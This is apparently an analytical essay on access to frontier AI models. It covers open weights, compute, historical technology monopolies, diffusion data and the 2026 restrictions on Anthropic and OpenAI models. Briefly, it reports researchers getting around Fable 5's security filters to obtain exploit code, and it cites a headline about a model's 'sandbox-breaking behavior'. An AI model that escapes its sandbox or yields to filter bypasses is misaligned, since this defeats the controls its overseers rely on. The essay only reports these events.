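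Moonshot kept some legal control over K3 after publishing its weights. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* explains that a company that sells access to AI models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A hospital could run K3 on its own computers without such an agreement, but a large hosting company would need one to offer K3 at a lower price than Moonshot.

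The case supports the optimists on one point. Although the owners of Fable and Sol did not agree to share them, within months anyone could download a model that did much of the same work. But Moonshot is an unusual outsider. It has the money, staff and chips to train one of the largest models in the world, and everyone else got access because it chose to publish its model.

### What the same ability costs later

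Copying does more for access when it lowers the price. AISI compared the cost of tasks that an older closed model and a newer open-weight one both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2, which was four months newer and cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was five months newer and cost $0.28. These results differ too much for a single rate to usefully describe how fast AI gets cheaper.

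The answer also depends on which ability the buyer needs. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks, so for buyers with short tasks the price fell by a factor of 45. But in the simulated network attack, a long task, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model, so it was no substitute for buyers with long tasks.

Developers advertise prices per token, which can be misleading because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. AISI put the cost of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, a factor of 71, compared with a factor of 45 per completed task. For GLM-5.2, the cost gap is larger per task (a factor of 2.5) than for a fixed number of tokens (1.8). The two measures cover different tasks, so the number of tokens used may explain only part of the difference between them.

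Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. But thezvi points out that the benchmark results came from running K3 at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than Fable or Sol did in similar tests. A customer who wants results that good may therefore save less than the per-token prices imply.

### The hold on compute

Running K3 takes far more hardware than most outsiders own. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 18 chips, and running the model requires additional memory. At the early 2025 price of $25,000 each, 18 chips alone would cost $450,000.

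Most people who use K3 will therefore rent it from a data centre owner. The published weights still help them, because they can choose among hosts and no host can withdraw the model from everyone. But their access now depends on the owners of compute. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

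Households eventually catch up by using smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched what the best models could do a year or less before, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*. That finding may not hold for tasks that need a very large model, and distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller.

Training a rival to a frontier model takes far more hardware than running one. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected that frontier laboratories would soon have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each and containing millions of chips. Google controlled more AI computing power than any other company that month, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Marciniak describes how such an advantage grows as compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and their money pays for more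 compute.

Law can keep outsiders from compute even when it is plentiful. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so Chinese developers have rented chips in other Asian countries. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu delayed its releases when the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026, even though data centres in the region had spare capacity. DeepSeek is trying to move to chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. If Chinese chipmakers catch up, this form of exclusion will weaken, but Epoch AI thought it unlikely that the gap between American and Chinese AI would narrow much within two or three years.

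The shortage also limits how many people an outsider can serve once it has a good model. Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions because demand for K3 was much greater than expected, according to *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

### Why a lag in months can mislead

A lag matters more when the leader is improving faster. If ability (measured, for instance, by the length of the longest task a model can reliably finish) doubles every D months, a developer L months behind trails by a factor of 2^(L/D). If ability doubles every four months, a four-month lag is a factor of 2. If it doubles every half month, the same lag spans eight doublings, which is a factor of 256.

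This is why thezvi could say that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open-weight models and still warn that "the months are denser now". The figures from late 2026 fit that warning. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind by Raschka's count, but Tom's Hardware reports that it scored 47 on an index of general ability, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The two writers may have used different measures, so the comparison is loose.

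The same gap matters more to a company, army or laboratory that competes with the owner, because it needs a model about as good as the owner's. A person who wants a tax return done loses nothing if the owner's model is 256 times better, as long as their own is good enough for the task.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. But Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, expects closed models to keep taking on more valuable tasks, leaving open models in "perpetual catch-up".

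### Could automated research make a lead permanent?

The strongest reason to think outsiders might never catch up is that AI could take over AI research. Each better model would then produce the next one sooner, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. If each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, outsiders who stay the same number of months behind will fall further behind in ability.

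Suppose the leader's first doubling takes four months, and a follower goes through the same steps four months later. The table shows how many times more capable the leader is than the follower, depending on whether each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the same time, or 25 percent more.

| Months since the leader started | Doublings speed up | Doublings keep pace | Doublings slow down |
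|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 30 | 2 | 1.5 |

In the first case, the doublings take 4 months, then 3.2, then 2.56, and the infinite series adds up to 20 months. Nothing can double infinitely many times, so something would have to slow the leader down before then, but by month 18 it is already far ahead. The follower is four months behind in every cell of the table. A fairly steady lag in Epoch AI's data therefore does not rule out a coming explosion, and anyone watching for one should measure how fast the leader is improving.

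Doublings could speed up because better AI makes research faster, but each further improvement may also take more research to find. In April 2026, an Epoch AI researcher estimated, rather than measured, the speed-up from using AI in research, calling it "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and saying this would probably change within a few years.

The main evidence against a rapid explosion is that AI research requires experiments as well as ideas. Laboratories already use most of their compute for experiments, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. If thinking and programming take half of a project's time and computation takes the other half, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. People who expect an explosion reply that good researchers waste fewer experiments and find ways to get more from each chip. That is plausible, but researchers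 would have to keep finding such improvements through each successive doubling.

A real follower might also do worse than the one in the table, which keeps up with the leader's old pace. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers, even with the same model. Epoch AI points out that the gap in ability could therefore widen while the gap in compute stays fixed. But the follower would know from the leader's results what was possible, and might skip the dead ends.

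Faster progress would also weaken some of the other routes. A departing employee's knowledge would go out of date within weeks. If models doubled in strength every half month, someone who took two months to get stolen weights running would be using a model 16 times weaker than the owner's latest. A leader that had stopped selling its best model would also have prevented outsiders from distilling it.

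A runaway leader would still need chips and electricity. If it rented its data centres, their owner, an outsider, could shut down the research or demand a share of what it produced.

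## How long did earlier monopolies on powerful technologies last?

Outsiders have so far stayed within months of matching the best AI models, but that record covers only a few years. Governments and companies have tried to guard other powerful technologies for much longer, and their success has varied widely.

### Britain's textile machines

In the late eighteenth century, British mills had the best cotton-spinning machines in the world, and Parliament tried to keep the machines and the people who understood them in the country. Acts going back to the reign of George I punished anyone who enticed a skilled worker abroad, and The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed summaries of these acts as a warning. From 1774, Parliament also banned the export of textile machines. The bans grew to cover cotton, steel and iron machinery, including parts, models and plans, according to another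 notice in The Gazette. They applied to ships' captains as well as exporters, and anyone who successfully sued an offender received half of the forfeited money.

None of this stopped Samuel Slater, who had learned how the machines worked at a mill in Derbyshire. In 1789, aged 21, he disguised himself as a farmer and sailed to New York, according to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*. He had memorised the design of Richard Arkwright's water frame, a water-powered spinning machine, so customs officers had no plans to find. A Rhode Island firm, Almy and Brown, had repeatedly tried and failed to start a spinning mill. In December 1790 Slater started the first permanent cotton-spinning mill in America, according to the National Park Service's *Early American Manufacturing*.

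Arkwright had patented the water frame in 1769, so Americans went without it for about 20 years. Britain's bans on the emigration of artisans and the export of machines lasted much longer. In 1824 a committee of MPs recommended repealing the laws on artisans, partly because they were keeping skilled workers out of Britain. According to the committee's report in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, many artisans abroad wrongly believed they had broken the law by leaving and were afraid to come home. Parliament let artisans emigrate that year but kept the ban on exporting machines.

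By then the government was already making exceptions. In 1826 William Huskisson, the minister for trade, told MPs that some machines could be exported because British manufacturers didn't expect this to hurt them, but he warned of "considerable mischief" if every kind could be (Hansard). The mathematician Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the ban sacrificed machine makers to the manufacturers who used their machines. The historian David Jeremy, who studied the government's records for *Damming the Flood*, found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time.

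William Gladstone introduced the bill that ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. A supporter of the bill told the House of Lords that it was "absolutely impossible" to prevent the exports, according to Hansard. People who wanted the ban repealed had a reason to call it useless, and Almy and Brown's failures suggest that it caused some delay, since the two needed someone who had run the machines and waited years for one to arrive.

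### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. It guarded its monopoly by keeping its work secret, buying up uranium ore, and passing a 1946 law that cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build one.

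The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave Soviet agents the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. But Soviet physicists could have designed their own, and spying probably saved them only a year or two. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. They produced a credible design in under three years.

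Making the explosive material is much harder. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, more than 80 percent of which went to the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took about 4 percent. Any new nuclear state has to build such plants or get the material from someone who has them, and large plants are difficult to hide.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, more than 80 years after the first test. This is the longest-lasting of the five cases, but exclusion explains only part of it, and exclusion is easier when outsiders don't want the technology very much. Germany and Japan could probably build a bomb but have chosen not to, under a treaty and with American protection. South Africa built six and then dismantled them.

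### Strong encryption

For most of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. American companies could generally sell abroad only deliberately weakened versions with short keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one from the export version of a web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and some larger machines. The American version of the browser used 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as many guesses as a 40-bit one.

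The mathematics was public, so the restriction worked only on people who relied on ready-made American software. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's code as a book, which volunteers in Europe scanned into a computer.

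In January 2000 the US government lifted most of its export restrictions on ordinary commercial encryption software. American companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and a plaintiff had argued in court that computer code was protected speech.

### The GPS signal

The US military built the satellite navigation system GPS and let civilians use it, but from 1990 it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal. A civilian receiver could be wrong by up to 100 metres, while military receivers could decrypt a more accurate signal. During the Gulf War the military switched the errors off for several months because it was short of military receivers and its soldiers were using civilian ones.

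Civilians also found a way to correct the errors. A station at a known location can compare its true position with the one GPS gives, then broadcast the correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations, even though another part of the government had added the errors.

President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight. No outsider forced him. The military could by then deny the signal within a particular region, and the harm of a worldwide error to civilian users outweighed its military benefit. But the United States still owned the satellites, so a country that wanted to be independent of them had to launch its own.

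### HIV drugs

In 1996 doctors began treating HIV with combinations of three drugs, which turned a usually fatal infection into one that people could live with for decades. The patent holders charged about $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year. Few people in Africa, where most of the deaths occurred, could pay anything close to that.

At the time, India granted patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself, so the Indian manufacturer Cipla could develop its own process and sell a copy. In February 2001 it offered a three-drug HIV combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year, at least 96 percent less than the patented drugs. The high price had therefore mostly reflected the patents, not the cost of production. In April 2001, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that would have made cheaper medicines easier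 to obtain.

Treatment spread much more slowly than the price fell. At the end of 2003, about 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were receiving the drugs, out of roughly six million who needed them. Even $350 was more than many patients or their governments could afford, and clinics lacked staff and tests. The number receiving treatment rose to about 6.6 million by the end of 2010, after foreign donors began paying for it on a large scale.

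### What leaked and what held

In all five cases, outsiders obtained the knowledge well before they had broad use of the technology, or at least no later.

| Technology | Time until outsiders had the knowledge | Time until they had broad use | What caused any extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water frame (in the US) | About 20 years | Began at the same time | Building more mills |
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | Still only nine states | Material, plants, treaties |
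| Strong encryption | None | Most of the 1990s | Export law |
| Accurate GPS | None | About 10 years | Owner's hold on the satellites |
| HIV combinations | None | 5 years to a cheap offer, longer for most patients | Patents, then lack of money |

Monopolies that relied on secrecy were the shortest, and those that relied on scarce materials and specialised industrial plants lasted longest. Legal monopolies fell in between because they held only where courts would enforce them and only while the government still wanted them. If AI follows the same pattern, whoever owns the chips will keep control longer than whoever owns the model.

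We can't tell from five famous cases how often secrets leak, though, because a secret that never leaked can't appear on such a list. Some secrets have lasted a long time. The Chamberlens, a family of doctors, kept the obstetric forceps to themselves for roughly a century. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Nobody leaked it, but American academics found the same idea independently a few years later. GCHQ didn't acknowledge its own discovery until 1997. If the academics had missed the idea, GCHQ might still be the only organization that has it.

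### How late countries adopt ordinary technologies

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 less closely guarded technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that, on average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

In a 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn inferred when a country adopted a technology from how its use grew over time. Use tends to grow fast at first and then more slowly, so if it is still climbing steeply, the country probably started late. For steam and motor merchant ships, whose invention they date to 1788, they estimated adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method often fails. Of 1,278 combinations of country and technology, only 836 gave a plausible and precise date, and almost 400 implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten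 years before its invention.

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in different countries has been shrinking for two centuries. In the draft, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. The trend was as strong before 1950 as after, so the faster adoption of computers and the internet continued an old pattern.

But early adoption doesn't mean wide use. A country with one telephone exchange in its capital has adopted the telephone. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the two for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Leaving out the adjustments for income and other conditions, their curve has the form

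log(use) = I + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the year, τ is the year of invention, and b and c describe how that technology normally spreads. D is the adoption lag, which shifts the curve to the right. I sets its height, and a country with a lower I uses the technology less even after the effect of a late start has faded.

The table gives their average lags for seven technologies. The last column converts their average for I into a percentage of the Western level, so 50 percent means the average country used the technology half as intensively as Western countries did.

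| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Intensity of use, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Adoption lags fell faster outside the West than within it, so poor countries now get new technologies almost as early as rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. For each year later that a technology was invented, its use outside the West was another 0.5 percent lower relative to the West, which adds up to almost 40 percent over a century. Year of invention accounts for only 11 percent of the variation, however, and the gap in use was smaller for the three digital technologies in the table than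 for telephones and cars, although larger than for spindles and ships.

The gap in use greatly widened the income gap between Western countries and the rest of the world. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri simulated a world in which differences in how intensively countries used technology stayed at their pre-industrial level, and found that the income ratio would have ended up almost where it began.

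They don't try to explain why use diverged. Their model allows for interest groups that get governments to hold back a technology, but also for missing roads and a lack of credit, so their results don't measure exclusion by owners. They also chose technologies with good data from rich and poor countries, so their sample would omit any technology that its owners had withheld completely.

The gap may be closing for the newest technologies. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo added six technologies to the analysis in 2026, including electric cars and three generations of mobile networks. They found that developing countries were catching up in how intensively they used technologies invented after 1990. Their use of 4G networks reached 135 percent of the level in advanced economies.

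That result is weaker than it looks. All the technologies in the post-1990 group are mobile networks. Fink and colleagues measured them by how many people lived within range of a signal, so someone who lives near a mast but can't afford a phone counts as much as someone who is online all day. For the internet, which the data measure more directly, they estimated intensity at about 44 percent of the advanced level.

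### Is a technology almost free once it works?

Ray Kurzweil argued in 2014 that only the rich can afford a technology while it works badly, and that "by the time a technology is perfected it is almost free". He was replying to Joseph Ting, a public health academic who feared that an elite would keep life extension and mental enhancement for itself. In their exchange, *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity*, Kurzweil wrote that the price of information technology falls by about 50 percent a year. He added that only the wealthy could afford mobile phones fifteen years earlier, and that there were about six billion of them by 2014.

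Ting replied that phones had spread but still differed in quality. He compared the latest iPhone with a Nokia that couldn't reach the internet, and pointed out that even a good phone is of limited use on a slow network. He expected enhancement to follow the same pattern, with the best and cheapest versions both improving but the gap between them remaining.

Kurzweil and Ting can both be right about phones. Suppose the quality that a dollar buys doubles every year, as Kurzweil's figure implies, and a poor buyer spends a sixteenth of what a rich one does. The poor buyer then gets what the rich one had four years earlier, since 2⁴ = 16. The poor buyer's phone improves every year, as Kurzweil says, but stays four years behind the rich buyer's, which is the kind of gap Ting describes.

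New technologies reach poor countries much sooner than they used to, which supports Kurzweil, but differences in how much countries use them support Ting. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries differed about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per person. These gaps closed by about 4 percent a year, a rate that would halve a gap in 17 years, and the gaps for technologies developed since 1925 closed three times as fast. This is real progress, but much slower than a price that halves every year would suggest.

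The guarded technologies are a bigger problem for Kurzweil's claim, because their owners restricted them even though they already worked. Throughout the 1990s, the US military deliberately degraded the GPS signal available to civilians, though it had an accurate one. Strong encryption cost no more to copy than weak encryption. HIV drug combinations were saving lives in rich countries for five years before anyone offered them cheaply to poor ones. Falling production costs make a technology cheap only if the owner passes on the savings or others are free to sell copies.

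Ting's gap in quality appeared even after the copies arrived. Cipla's $350 combination contained stavudine, a drug that can damage the nerves and disfigure the face. By 2009, when the World Health Organization recommended phasing it out everywhere, doctors in rich countries had largely replaced it with safer drugs, but many patients in Africa were still taking it.

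## Who has been denied access to frontier AI models, and for how long?

In 2026, AI companies and the US government restricted access to several working frontier models. Within weeks, the paying public usually got a version with some abilities blocked. Versions with fewer limits went only to organisations that the developer or the government had approved. Twice, the government kept a model from customers its developer wanted to serve.

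### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to offer to the public. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

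Eleven launch partners got access, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar models. It gave them up to $100 million of free use, so price didn't keep others out. One partner, Google, competes with Anthropic, which counts a little against a purely commercial motive, though Google also owns part of Anthropic.

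On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced security tools. The roughly 200 on Anthropic's list were at most 0.1 percent of them.

The public waited 63 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) described it as the most powerful model the company had made for wider use. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but adds automated filters that block risky requests about computer security and biology. Mythos 5 has fewer filters and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

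### The order against Fable 5

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who was sending Fable 5 a message about once a minute, logged the first failure at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived (Willison, 2026).

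Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. But the government had not published it when lawyers began analysing it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), access to Fable 5 was cut off because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from its lowest tier, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, cutting off Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted to make the model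 available again.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models, and staff and compute for testing them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained what had changed about access by foreign nationals, which the order was supposed to prevent.

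Fable 5's users lost access for 19 days, until it returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 had returned on 26 June for more than 100 American organisations, as The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reported. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for foreign partners.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of all its customers. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company did this at the government's request and expected a general release within weeks. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 partners, and The Next Web (2026) reported that officials approved them one at a time.

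OpenAI agreed to this but opposed making it a lasting arrangement, because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders". The general release came on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026), so everyone else waited 13 days.

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that let officials test advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) explains that companies' participation was supposed to be voluntary. Quartz points out that a list of approved customers went beyond this voluntary testing. OpenAI was also in a poor position to refuse, because the government had forced its main competitor to withdraw a product two weeks earlier.

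In July CNBC cited two unnamed people who said that the government was now choosing which companies could use the newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the claim that Anthropic needed government approval for its list of Glasswing partners and that OpenAI needed it for Daybreak, a similar programme. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reports a White House official's reply that the White House does not approve AI releases by private companies. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials can approve a list of customers without formally approving a release.

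### Restrictions that lasted

The restriction on Mythos has lasted much longer, although Anthropic has loosened it. From August, businesses with a Claude Enterprise plan could use Mythos 5 indirectly, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*). In September only American organisations could get the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026) on mythos.one, a personal website. In October Anthropic let security teams apply for three levels of access, though its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) excludes anyone on the free plan.

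Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can buy the model, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68 percent less than Mythos Preview. By its release, the public had gone more than seven months without access to a version free of the extra filters.

Most people lose little by not having Mythos 5.2, because Fable 5.2 is the same model. On a test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. People who work in security or biology lose more. When Fable blocks a security request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results on 1,829 known software flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of them, about 150 more flaws than Opus 5.5,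 which is newer than Opus 4.8 and found 81.3 percent with its safeguards off.

In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer filter blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. It considers the new safeguards just as strong.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it let customers use the model but gave only a small group of testers access to its full computer security abilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

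| Restriction | Who decided | Who went without | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Everyone except about 50, later 200, organisations | Attackers could exploit software flaws | 63 days until a filtered successor |
| Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | Foreign nationals; in practice, everyone | A way around the filters | 19 days |
| Mythos 5, full shutdown | US Commerce Department | All its users | The same | 14 days for over 100 US organisations; longer for others |
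| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Everyone except about 20 partners | Security testing | 13 days |
| Mythos 5 to 5.2, without extra filters | Anthropic, with government involvement | Everyone except vetted organisations | Misuse in security and biology | Over 5 months by mid-November |
| Astra's full security abilities | OpenAI | Everyone except selected testers | Possible use in cyberattacks | Began in September |

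In total, paying customers had no access to any version of a Mythos-class model on 82 of the 217 days between 7 April and 10 November, or 38 percent.

### China's talks

American restrictions may encourage other governments to impose their own. In July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu attended. The proposal covered open-weight and unreleased models, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026). Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing had watched Washington control access to models like Mythos and wanted the same ability.

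Such a rule would hurt people outside both governments. Semafor points out that many American businesses depend on cheap Chinese models, and that China has promoted its open models as a development tool for poorer countries. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later that month despite the talks, and people could keep using the copies of K3 they had downloaded even if new models were banned.

Governments can also exclude developers instead of users. The US rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries took effect on 19 November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

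### What ordinary users can get

These restrictions affected the newest models while more people than ever were using AI. By OpenAI's count, more than 800 million people a week used ChatGPT in October 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's population. Use by firms is harder to measure. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 88 percent of organisations used AI somewhere in their business, but only about a tenth of American firms told the Census Bureau that autumn that they used it to produce goods or services. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms, most of them small, while McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from larger companies.

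For most of these users, money is a bigger obstacle than vetting. Anthropic's free plan includes neither Fable nor Opus, the tier below Fable, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), so free users have gone without these models even when no security rule applied. OpenAI offers cheaper access by selling smaller models. At launch, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $6 per million output tokens, a fifth of the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

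How much ability users give up by choosing a cheaper model depends on their work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects, while the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 21.3 percent. On a test of office work, however, Opus 5.5 was rated slightly higher than Fable 5.2. Someone who mostly writes reports would therefore gain little from the more expensive model, but a freelancer competing for projects could lose a lot without it.

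### The case for restricting access

People who favour restrictions argue that a developer can end a delay at any time but can't take back a dangerous model's weights after publishing them. Hosted access is easier to withdraw, as the June order showed, but an attacker who has already used the model to find a flaw will still know about it after losing access.

Computer security illustrates the argument because a model can find flaws faster than people can repair them. By June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic considered checking, reporting and fixing them the slow part. If the public had received the model on the same day as the partners, attackers could have used it to look for the same flaws before they were fixed. Some people with no stake in Anthropic accepted this reasoning, including Willison in his post *Anthropic’s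 Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

The value of such a delay depends on how long attackers would otherwise go without a similar model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI caught up sooner on at least one measure, reporting on 26 June, 80 days after the Mythos announcement, that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code. But OpenAI also filtered its model, so criminals who wanted an unfiltered one had to rely on open weights. Even Kimi K3, published at the end of July, fell well short in the browser tests. So defenders probably had a head start of almost four months or more, if nobody stole the weights.

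### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separately considered openness about code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, since one person's use of knowledge doesn't leave less for others. He also thought openness might make it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits of AI.

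Bostrom worried more about the period just before very advanced AI arrives. If the leading developer is 12 months ahead, it can adopt a safety measure that delays its model by six months and still finish first. But if rivals have used its published code to cut the lead to three months, a developer that adopts the measure will lose to one that doesn't. He concluded that openness about code and science could tighten the race, while openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in both the short and the long term.

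The argument assumes the leader would use its lead to work on safety, but the leader could use it to get further ahead. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, raised a different objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that rules confining powerful models to a few companies would create a dangerous concentration of power, because the people with full access would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Bostrom also saw this danger. He and Howard differ mainly over whether a reckless race or a monopoly would be worse, and the events of 2026 don't settle that.

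Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called for better evidence in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed measuring a model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools, and found too little research to say how large that risk was for open models. Two of the 2026 cases seem to differ on this measure. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that years of human review had missed, so its marginal risk was probably large. The technique that led to the Fable 5 order seems to have added almost no risk, if Anthropic's comparison with older models is right.

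### The power of the gatekeepers

Even a justified restriction gives power to whoever decides who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the AI companies as a new centre of power in the security industry, because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, had access to Mythos Preview from the first day. A smaller competitor outside the programme had to look for the same flaws with a weaker model, and its customers might reasonably have switched to a company with access.

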